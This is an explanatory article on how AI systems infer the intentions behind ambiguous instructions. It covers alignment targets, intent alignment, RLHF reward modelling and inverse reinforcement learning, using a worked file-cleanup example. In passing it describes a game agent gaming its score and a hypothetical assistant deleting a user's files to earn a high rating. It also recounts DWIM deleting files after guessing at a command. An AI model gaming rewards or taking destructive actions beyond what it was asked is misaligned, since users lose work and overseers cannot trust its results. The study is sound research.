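# Learning what people prefer and learning what they intend: how AI systems infer the aim behind ambiguous instructions

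## Preferences, instructions and intentions

People direct AI systems mainly through short written requests, which leave most of what the writer wants unsaid. Developers train the systems beforehand, largely on people's judgements of which answers are better, but those people never saw the request and did not know who would write it. The system therefore has to infer the aim of the request from evidence that does not state it. Researchers count this as part of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want or value, though they do not all mean the same thing by "want".

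A person who types "clear out the old files in my project folder" to an assistant that can move and delete files may want it to delete only the temporary files that programs leave behind, such as caches and abandoned exports. They may instead want everything over a year old archived, or deleted. The instruction fits all three. If the assistant deletes files the person wanted archived, they lose work, whereas the opposite mistake leaves their disk full.

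An instruction is the words a person uses. Their intention is the outcome they want the request to bring about, including limits they did not state, such as leaving a signed contract alone. A preference is a ranking of options, and it can differ from the intention. Someone might set out to delete everything without having thought of keeping an archive, but choose the folder with an archive if they saw both results side by side. A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they know it. If a tax inspector will ask for two-year-old invoices in March, keeping them is in the person's interest, even if they have forgotten the invoices exist.

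### Six things a system could align with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possible targets for an AI system that acts for one person. The system would treat the folder differently under each target.

| Target | The system does what... | With the folder, it... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | applies one fixed sense of "old" and removes every file that fits, the signed contract included |
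| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | works out which result the person is after and produces that one |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | checks what the person has kept, reopened and deleted before, and treats these files the same way |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | acts as the person would ask if they knew what each file held and which had no other copy |
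| Interests | is objectively best for the person | keeps the invoices, even if the person wants them gone |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines this | also keeps files that other people have a right to, whatever the owner wants |

Gabriel argues for each target by criticizing the one before it. He illustrates the problem with plain instructions using King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled endlessly, scoring high without finishing the race. Technical researchers largely agree that nobody wants such literal obedience. Gabriel calls the remaining problem the "instruction-intention gap", and he thinks closing it may take a full model of human language and of the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. A system that doesn't know what invoices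 are for is unlikely to guess that "old files" was not meant to include them.

Intentions can also be mistaken or incomplete. The person may mean to delete everything over a year old because they have forgotten that the only copy of a dataset is fourteen months old. Or they may have no intention about some of the files. Gabriel draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that intentions belong to plans that are usually partial, with details for the person to fill in later. A fast system will reach those details before the person has decided them.

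Revealed preferences have the advantage that a system can observe them in behaviour, and welfare economists have long studied how to learn from it. But people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt to what they have. For example, a person who has never archived anything may never have had the disk space. Behaviour also covers only the situations that have come up, so it is a poor guide to emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which adopts Gabriel's list, describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person can click on a link without gaining from it or valuing what it leads to.

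Informed preferences, which Gabriel's abstract calls "ideal" ones, are what people would prefer if their ignorance and bad reasoning were corrected. Nobody can observe these preferences, so the system has to filter what it does observe, and somebody has to choose the filter. Informed preferences can also be unethical. An embezzler who knows exactly what is in the old ledgers wants them gone all the more, and destroying them may well be in the embezzler's interest too. Only the last target clearly rules this out. Gabriel ends up favouring principles that combine the targets, so that a person directs the system freely within limits, such as a bar on harming others. The rest of his article is about which principles to use and who picks them, which is a question for political philosophy.

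IEAI (2026), the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, still uses this list to argue that preferences, instructions, interests and values serve different purposes in alignment. AI companies make similar distinctions in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, written for Anthropic's Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to read a person's immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally". They also ask it to attend to the goals behind the request, to standards the person would not think to mention, to the person's right to decide their own affairs, and to their wellbeing. They give the example of a user who asks for one bug to be fixed and presumably wants the whole program to work. The model should point out other bugs but need not fix them. By the same reasoning, if the person with the folder is short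 of space, the assistant might mention a very large video from last week but leave it where it is.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. It also limits what the assistant may do based on a guess about intent. The assistant can advise a user on a dispute with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Under this rule, even if the assistant correctly guessed that the person wanted disk space, it could not also empty the downloads folder. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec.

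### Trying to do what someone wants

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment more narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H, the person it works for, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is aiming at "whatever H wants", even though it is mistaken about what that is. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Similarly, an assistant that honestly concludes that the person wants all files over a year old deleted, and deletes them, counts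 as aligned even if the person wanted them archived and has now lost them.

OpenAI draws the line elsewhere. Under "misaligned goals", it lists the case of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", and it gives misunderstanding the task as one possible cause. Under Christiano's definition, that misunderstanding would be a failure of competence. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but prefers his own because the broader one includes problems he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. There is also a practical case for his distinction. Suppose a second assistant deletes the same files because its training made it aim for a high rating, and an empty desktop looks like good work. More information about the user would have prevented the first assistant's mistake, but it might only help the second assistant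 get its high rating.

Christiano treats some inference as part of alignment. An aligned system would try to find out what H wants in the way H wants, which includes judging whether a question is worth interrupting H. He calls the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and writes that nobody will be able to build a system that fits the definition until someone clarifies the phrase.

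### How much of a person to learn

One way to make the phrase more manageable is to have the system learn less about what the person wants. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. A narrow learner learns the aims a person is pursuing in a task, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner learns what the person wants over the very long term, so thoroughly that it could go on pursuing their goals after their death. In the folder example, a narrow learner needs to know that the person wants space, needs to keep the dataset and would hate to find everything renamed. An ambitious learner might conclude that the project is a waste of the person's life, and act on that conclusion.

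Ambitious learning runs into questions that people cannot answer consistently about themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many such cases. Narrow learning may be too limited. Machines that plan much better than people will be most useful for plans that no person would have thought of, and a system that has learned only familiar subgoals may have learned little that helps with such plans. Christiano responds that some narrow aims apply widely. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they use, to gain resources, and to understand better what they want. A system that had learned those aims well could use its full abilities to pursue them and leave the broader questions about their values to its users. He adds that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very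 capable systems is still poorly understood.

*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term in a second, looser sense, defined by results. The system behaves as people want in some limited domain, and nobody expects this to carry over to new circumstances. Imitation alone can meet this definition. An assistant could do so by copying how the person tidied their last ten folders, even though it would have learned no aim and could go badly wrong with a different kind of folder.

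Both ends of the spectrum assume that the person already has a definite preference or intention for the system to learn. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) traces this assumption to machine learning research, which tends to treat a user's intent as "latent but stable", meaning hidden but already formed. Researchers in human-computer interaction treat intent as something people construct by reflecting and comparing. The person with the folder may have had no view on the year-old files until they saw them listed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the point to preferences: if interaction helps form them, a system can score well on satisfying them by changing what people want. This matters more for a request for career advice than for the folder, since most people know which files they need once they see the names. Even with the folder, though, asking the user a question may lead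 them to form an intention they did not have before.

### "Do What I Mean"

Programmers were working on a small version of the problem by about 1970. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Warren Teitelman recalls typing one night on a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. He reasoned that any competent programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he meant to type, even without knowing what the program was for. So he wrote DWIM, "Do What I Mean", for a version of the programming language Lisp. He dates it to 1970, while Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives 1968.

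DWIM started up when the computer encountered a name it could not interpret. It compared the name with a list of known ones, allowing for common slips such as doubled or transposed letters. If the closest match was close enough, it corrected the name, printed a notice and continued. Otherwise it prompted the user to approve the correction. If the user didn't answer after a while, it accepted or rejected the correction according to how close the match was. Users could also choose a "trusting" mode, which made most corrections without approval, or a "cautious" mode, which required approval first. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's chapter on *DWIM* argues that a wrong correction did no harm, because the program had already hit an error and the user could undo the change. It makes an exception for a correction that set off something destructive, but reports no known case at the time.

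Programmers' folklore includes such a case from a different program. According to FOLDOC's entry *DWIM*, taken from the Jargon File, a collection of hacker lore, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre PARC. A colleague there typed `delete *$` to remove backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the program reported that it was interpreting the command as `delete *` and began deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after it had deleted half a dozen or so.

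Even if the story is embellished, it shows how guessing at someone's meaning can do damage that literal obedience would have avoided. The colleague had typed exactly what he meant, and because there were no backup files, the command as typed would have deleted nothing. DWIM could not have detected the ambiguity in the folder request, because it acted only when a command failed, and all three readings of "clear out the old files" run without an error message.

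### Terms and evidence

Current systems rely on learned scores, whereas DWIM used a spelling list. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number rating how good it is. For the person who wanted an archive, it would give a high number to a folder whose old files are safely archived, a lower number to an untouched folder, and a very low number to a folder whose old files no longer exist. A policy is what the system does in each situation it may meet. In reinforcement learning, the system adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

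Nobody can write out a reward function for every request people might make, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer an annotator (a person paid to compare answers) would choose. Its score serves as the reward in preference training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that the best-known form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste the same way.

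The score can also leave out the user's intention. A standard reward model scores an answer *y* to a request *x*. If the three people with project folders type the same words and the system knows nothing else about them, *x* is identical for all three, and so is the score for "deleted everything over a year old". *A-IPO* (2025), a proposed training method, adds the inferred intention *I* as a third input. Its reward, *r′(x, y, I)*, is higher when the answer matches that intention.

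The system still has to infer *I*, and it will rarely be certain. A belief over intentions is the set of probabilities it gives to the things the user may have meant, here the temporary files, the archive and the full deletion. Four kinds of evidence can shift those probabilities. Words are the most direct, and include the request itself and anything else the person has said, such as a complaint that morning about a full disk. In examples, someone shows how to do the job, perhaps by sorting one folder by hand. Behaviour is what the person does for their own reasons, like reopening a three-year-old spreadsheet every month. Comparisons are choices between two answers, which annotators usually make with none of their own files at risk.

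## What a system learns from comparisons between answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI applied preference training to its language model GPT-3. They called the result InstructGPT, and their stated goal was a model that acts as the user intends.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Developers use comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or whether an explanation is clear.

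### From a choice to a score

OpenAI started with prompts, most of which customers had typed into its online test page. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of them, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers that the system had written. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. It discarded ties and recorded each remaining pair as the prompt, the answer the contractor chose and the answer they rejected.

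It then used these records to train a reward model, whose score for an answer is a number, *r*. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects this number to the annotators' choices:

P(annotator chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. You therefore can't tell from a score of 3 alone whether a user got what they wanted.

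For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by 2. Averaged over many pairs, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match how often annotators make each choice.

In the last step, the system answers about 31,000 prompts with no human judging the results. The reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to the version that had learned by imitation. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximize is

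r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used a β of 0.02. It also mixed in some ordinary text prediction to preserve skills that GPT-3 already had. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs.

### The annotator's guess

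The contractors had not written the customers' prompts. OpenAI asked them to infer what the writer intended as best they could, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. In its instructions for the final evaluation, OpenAI counted "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as helpful. It also approved of asking for clarification when a prompt was too confusing, although clarifying questions tend to get lower ratings when only a single reply is judged.

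Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator who has only the prompt may understand it differently from the customer. They cited Gabriel's list of targets and wrote that they had aligned the model to "the inferred user intention". But the annotators did the inferring, and the training records don't contain what they inferred. An annotator may have taken "clear out the old files" to mean the temporary ones and picked an answer on that basis, but the reward model gets only the words of the prompt and the pick. Skipping very unclear prompts also kept some of the requests that most needed interpretation out of the data.

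The comparisons never included the user's situation, because the annotators could not see where anyone would use an answer. Whether a command that deletes files is a good answer, for example, depends on whether the user has a backup.

Training data also tends to leave out how strongly the annotator preferred an answer. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale to record how much better one answer was. Nearly all developers nevertheless reduce such judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A choice between two good answers that differ by a comma then looks the same in the data as a choice between a working command and one that wipes the disk.

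### When people mean different things by the same words

A company can avoid having other people guess what users meant by letting the users choose between answers. ChatGPT, for example, has shown users two answers to their own prompt and asked which they prefer. But the reward model still lacks information about what they meant, so it can learn to score answers wrongly even when everyone chooses honestly.

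Suppose many people ask a chatbot, "How do I clear out old files in a project folder?" Of them, 60% want to delete the files and 40% want to archive them. Answer A gives a command that deletes old files, so it is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second. Answer B gives a command for each purpose and explains which is which. It takes a little longer to read, so it is worth 0.9 to everyone.

Deleters choose A, which is better for them by 0.1, and archivers choose B, which is better for them by 0.9. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons. The loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A gets the higher reward, even though its average value is 0.6 and B's is 0.9.

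Reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, a policy that maximized the formula exactly would make A exp(0.41/β) times as likely as B. With a β of 1, that factor is 1.5, which reproduces the 60–40 split. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, it is 1.5 to the power of 50, or more than 600 million. Real training stops well short of the exact maximum, but it still pushes towards a chatbot that almost never gives the archivers the instructions they want.

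The example assumes that deleters choose A every time, even though they gain only 0.1 from it. If people hesitated over close calls as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, with the values above as their scores, deleters would choose A only 52% of the time, while archivers would choose B 71% of the time. A would then win 43% of the comparisons, and B would get the higher reward. Hesitation therefore preserves some information about how much people care, which is lost when they always choose the answer they prefer. Even more can be lost when annotators guess what the instruction means, because if they all reasonably settled on the likelier meaning, deletion, A would win every comparison.

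Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". When an instruction is ambiguous, the hidden context is what the user meant. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is a small gain for most users and a large loss for those who need the money.

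They also showed that in such cases, a reward model that has unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and can assign any scores ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of beating the alternatives. It can produce odd results, as adding a third answer to the example shows. Answer C gives general advice about tidy folders and is worth 0.5 to everyone.

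| Answer | Value to deleters (60%) | Value to archivers (40%) | Average value | Share of wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deletion command | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% (60% against B, 60% against C) |
| B: both commands | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 70% (40% against A, 100% against C) |
| C: general advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% (40% against A, 0% against B) |

B now gets the highest reward because it easily beats C, even though A and B haven't changed. The deleters could return A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's share of wins to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive to misreport whenever developers pool their choices.

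Collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem. Suppose B were so badly written that it was worth only 0.55 to everyone. Every comparison in the table would come out the same, but A would now have the higher average value. No method could tell from the choices which of the two situations it was in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no learning method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

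They also identify conditions under which pooling does little harm. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, the learned order normally matches the order of the averages. The folder example breaks this condition because the value of A depends entirely on what the user meant, while the value of B doesn't depend on it at all. The condition will often fail in the same way when an answer that assumes one meaning is compared with one that covers several.

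### Learning a range of values

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to have the reward model learn a distribution of values for each answer. In one version, it learns an average μ and a spread s, and the chance that A beats B becomes

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible values.

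The table shows how comparisons can reveal a spread. A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, yet B always beats C. Single scores can't reproduce this, because if A scores above B and B scores far above C, A should beat C at least as often as B does. A wide spread of scores for A can reproduce it, since A is then sometimes the best of the three and sometimes the worst.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half, but the reward model's input did not include which criterion applied. The test measured r², the share of the variation in value that the visible text accounts for. In the version with an average and a spread, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.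 The lower combined figure showed that the method could detect missing information without anyone pointing it out.

Cautious scoring, which rates each answer near the bottom of its range instead of at its average, helped with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. The fixed-values version did so for 32% without cautious scoring and 13% with it. With cautious scoring, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

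In the folder example, cautious scoring would rank B above A because A is sometimes worth nothing. It would also rank C above A, even though A is worth more on average, so it can reward vagueness. In a short talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) called detection the main use of the method: a wide spread is a sign that developers should look more closely at their data and perhaps record more of the missing context. Even if a system knows that people disagree about A, it can't tell from that what the current user wants.

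### Whether annotators have preferences to report

Everyone in the folder example knows what they want, but survey researchers have found for decades that people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same happens in preference training, and they call these responses non-attitudes. They distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Constructed preferences can reflect real concerns, but different wording may bring up different ones. Other responses come from carelessness or a misunderstood task.

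To look for such responses, they used two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores out of 100. They looked for cases where the same person rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person in PRISM rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

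Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of the PRISM cases, in which a person had rated exactly the same prompt and answer more than once. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions are weak evidence about annotation in general, because the researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency. They also identified non-attitudes partly by whether the content gave anyone a reason to have an opinion.

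Their most striking result is that removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The reversed judgements are not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. Also, the PluriHarms annotators were scoring prompts, and choosing between two answers side by side may be easier.

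Annotators can pass consistency tests even if they interpret a word differently from each other or from the user, which matters a great deal when a system is learning what people intend. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass. An annotator who read "clear out" as "delete" every time would also pass, despite being wrong about every user who meant "archive".

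### Three jobs an annotator can have

Annotators may also disagree because nobody has told them whose judgement they should give. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about something independent of the designers, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they can have authority as representatives of the public, like a small legislature, so their decision counts because of who they are. The last column of the table applies these roles to answers A and B.

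| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | With the folder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Mostly error | Designers who want both meanings covered tell annotators to choose B |
| Evidence | People who know the facts, or who resemble the users | Error about facts, but useful information about people's views | Annotators reveal that about 60% mean deletion and 40% mean archiving |
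| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | A real difference that needs a fair procedure | The group decides how far a large benefit to a minority outweighs a small cost to the majority |

Coyne places InstructGPT under the extension role because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered the annotators' questions in a chat room and favoured applicants who agreed with them. Anthropic's research from the same year fits the evidence role better, because Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne warns that many instructions don't make the annotators' role clear, so the reward model learns from a mixture of some annotators' own views and others' guesses about company policy or public opinion.

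OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If their job was to extend the researchers' judgement, the remaining disagreement was largely noise, but if it was to provide evidence of what customers meant, some of that disagreement was what OpenAI needed to learn. OpenAI could rarely have seen disagreement over a particular comparison, because it had only one person judge most of them to save money. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and giving annotators a suitable role in each. For the folder question, experts could check whether the commands work, while ordinary computer users say what they would have meant by the words.

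### Comparing parts of a longer task

Developers must also assume something about how people turn an opinion into a choice. This assumption matters most when annotators compare parts of a longer task. Suppose they watch two short recordings of an assistant working on the project folder. In one, the assistant has freed 20 gigabytes by deleting files and is about to delete the signed contract. In the other, it has freed nothing yet but is halfway through making a safe archive.

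Researchers usually assume that people compare partial returns, the reward collected during each recording. If the reward is for freeing space, people should then prefer the deletion. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider what is likely to happen after the recording ends. They compare a car that is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost any points, but most people would prefer its driving.

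Their alternative formula uses regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point. Take a task that costs 1 point per step, with the goal five steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. Walking towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while walking away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The chance that a person prefers one recording to another is then σ of the difference in regret, with the lower regret more likely to win.

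Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and payoffs of a simple game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

The wrong formula can also leave a system unable to tell what a person wants. If all the recordings are equally long, adding the same number of points to every step doesn't change which one has the higher partial return. Choices based on partial return therefore fit a task that subtracts 1 point per step just as well as a task that adds 1 point per step. The best plan is to reach the goal quickly if each step subtracts a point, but never to reach it if each step adds one.

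In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tried to make people's choices fit a chosen formula while keeping the payoffs fixed. Showing people each route's partial return or regret worked for both formulas, but a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function. Teaching people to calculate them also worked, at least within the same game. In a new game, only the training in partial return still clearly affected people's choices. Regret was harder to calculate, and those who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating.

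Changing the question is much easier. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved people's choices slightly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but by too little to rule out chance. With only nine people per question, the test was unlikely to detect anything but large effects. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to move people towards a third formula moved them towards regret instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most preference training for language models uses judgments of single replies, for which these formulas give much the same results. They expect the differences to matter more as developers train models on longer tasks.

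### Comparisons with a clear winner

Much of the trouble described here arises when people who type the same words want different answers, or when annotators have no firm view. Many comparisons involve neither problem. If an answer to the folder question contains a command that fails with an error, people who want to delete and people who want to archive will both reject it. The reward model can then learn to score that answer low without any information about what each person meant. It also learns something about intentions, because nearly everyone who asks for a command wants one that works, though few would think to say so.

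InstructGPT's results suggest that systems can learn a lot from such cases. Annotators preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. It also followed explicit limits, such as a maximum length, more often than GPT-3 did. On tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they do not propose abandoning the method.

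Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as those who had, so it had not simply learned the tastes of a few people. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72% accuracy, and those of annotators in the group left out with 70%. However, the people in both tests were contractors reading prompts written by customers. Their agreement is good evidence that InstructGPT's answers suited the prompts as an outsider would understand them, but the customers never said whether that was what they had meant.

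## Why behaviour and examples fit many different goals

A system can also learn from what people do with their own files, so annotators don't have to guess what strangers meant. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two uses of the technique. An engineer who wants a machine to copy an expert doesn't need to know what the expert is trying to achieve, as long as the copy works. Someone who wants to learn a person's intentions has to identify the actual goal, which is much harder.

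### From actions to a reward function

The calculation depends on a human model, an assumption about how a person's aims produce their actions. The simplest one is that people always take the best action available. A common alternative, the Boltzmann-rational model, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

P(action a in situation s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over every available action a′)

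Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action *a* now and act as well as possible afterwards. The number β describes how reliably they choose well. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the best action. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β times the difference in Q in place of the difference in scores.

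Suppose a system watches someone sort old files and considers two possible aims. If the person wants to keep copies, archiving a file earns 2 more units of reward than deleting it. If they want the files gone, deleting earns 2 more. With β at 1, they would archive a file 88% of the time under the first aim and 12% under the second. If both aims seemed equally likely beforehand, one archived file raises the probability of the first to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. Practical methods search far more than two reward functions, and many return only the one that fits best.

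Unlike a copy of the person's behaviour, a reward function lets a system plan for situations the person never faced, or plan better than they did. But a wrong reward function also does the most damage in these cases, because the person's own actions no longer show what to do.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even if the human model is correct, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If the model requires only that people act optimally, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since no action is better than any other. A system that learned this reward would have no basis for choosing one action over another. The Boltzmann model rules out this reward for anyone who consistently favours some actions, because under that model a person with nothing to gain would choose at random.

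Multiplying every reward by the same positive number usually makes no difference. If someone archives 88% of their files, their reward for archiving might be 2 higher than for the alternative with a β of 1, or 1 higher with a β of 2. The best plan is the same in both cases, whatever the setting. The difference would matter only if the system had to weigh this person's reward against something measured separately, such as a colleague's reward.

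Potential shaping is less obvious. It moves reward from one step of a task to another:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the situation that follows the action, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

Suppose a person can delete their old files at once, which is worth 8 to them, or make an archive first and delete the originals one step later. Under R₁, making the archive earns nothing and deleting the originals afterwards earns 10. With γ at 0.9, the archive route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so they take it. If Φ is 10 when the archive exists and the originals are still there, and 0 otherwise, then under the resulting R₂ making the archive earns 9 and deleting the originals afterwards earns nothing, so the route is still worth 9. R₁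 could describe someone who wants a clean folder with nothing lost, and R₂ someone who just likes making archives, but both people behave identically.

As long as γ stays the same, the two rewards also lead to the same best plans in new environments. If γ changes, the best plans can differ. With γ at 0.5, the archive route is still worth 9 under R₂ but only 5 under R₁, so the best plan under R₁ is to delete at once.

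Other differences in goals show up only when actions start to have different results. Suppose files put in the trash on one computer stay recoverable half the time and are permanently lost the other half. One person values a recoverable file at 2 and a lost one at 0, while another has the opposite values. Trashing a file is worth 1 on average to both of them, so if leaving it alone is worth 0.5, both will trash it. On a new computer where trashed files always stay recoverable, the first person would still trash the file, but the second would leave it alone.

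Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard human models can guarantee a reward function that works for every new discount factor or environment. However, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they point to earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining observations from several environments. Here, watching the two people at the second computer for a few days would be enough to tell them apart.

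### When nobody knows how the person plans

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2017) describes an ambiguity that more observation may not remove. The paper supposes a system already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The system then has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents the person's aims, and a planner, which is everything that turns those aims into actions, including biases and mistakes.

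Many splits produce the same behaviour. The table shows three of them for a person who archives their old files.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the person archives |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want to, and they act on it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate archiving, and always do what they hate |
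| Ignores rewards | 0 for everything | They have no aim |

All three explanations predict the person's actions perfectly, yet a system that accepted the second and tried to help would do anything except archive. More sensible explanations can be reversed in the same way. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, they still fit it after the reward is reversed and the planner is changed to treat every reward as its opposite.

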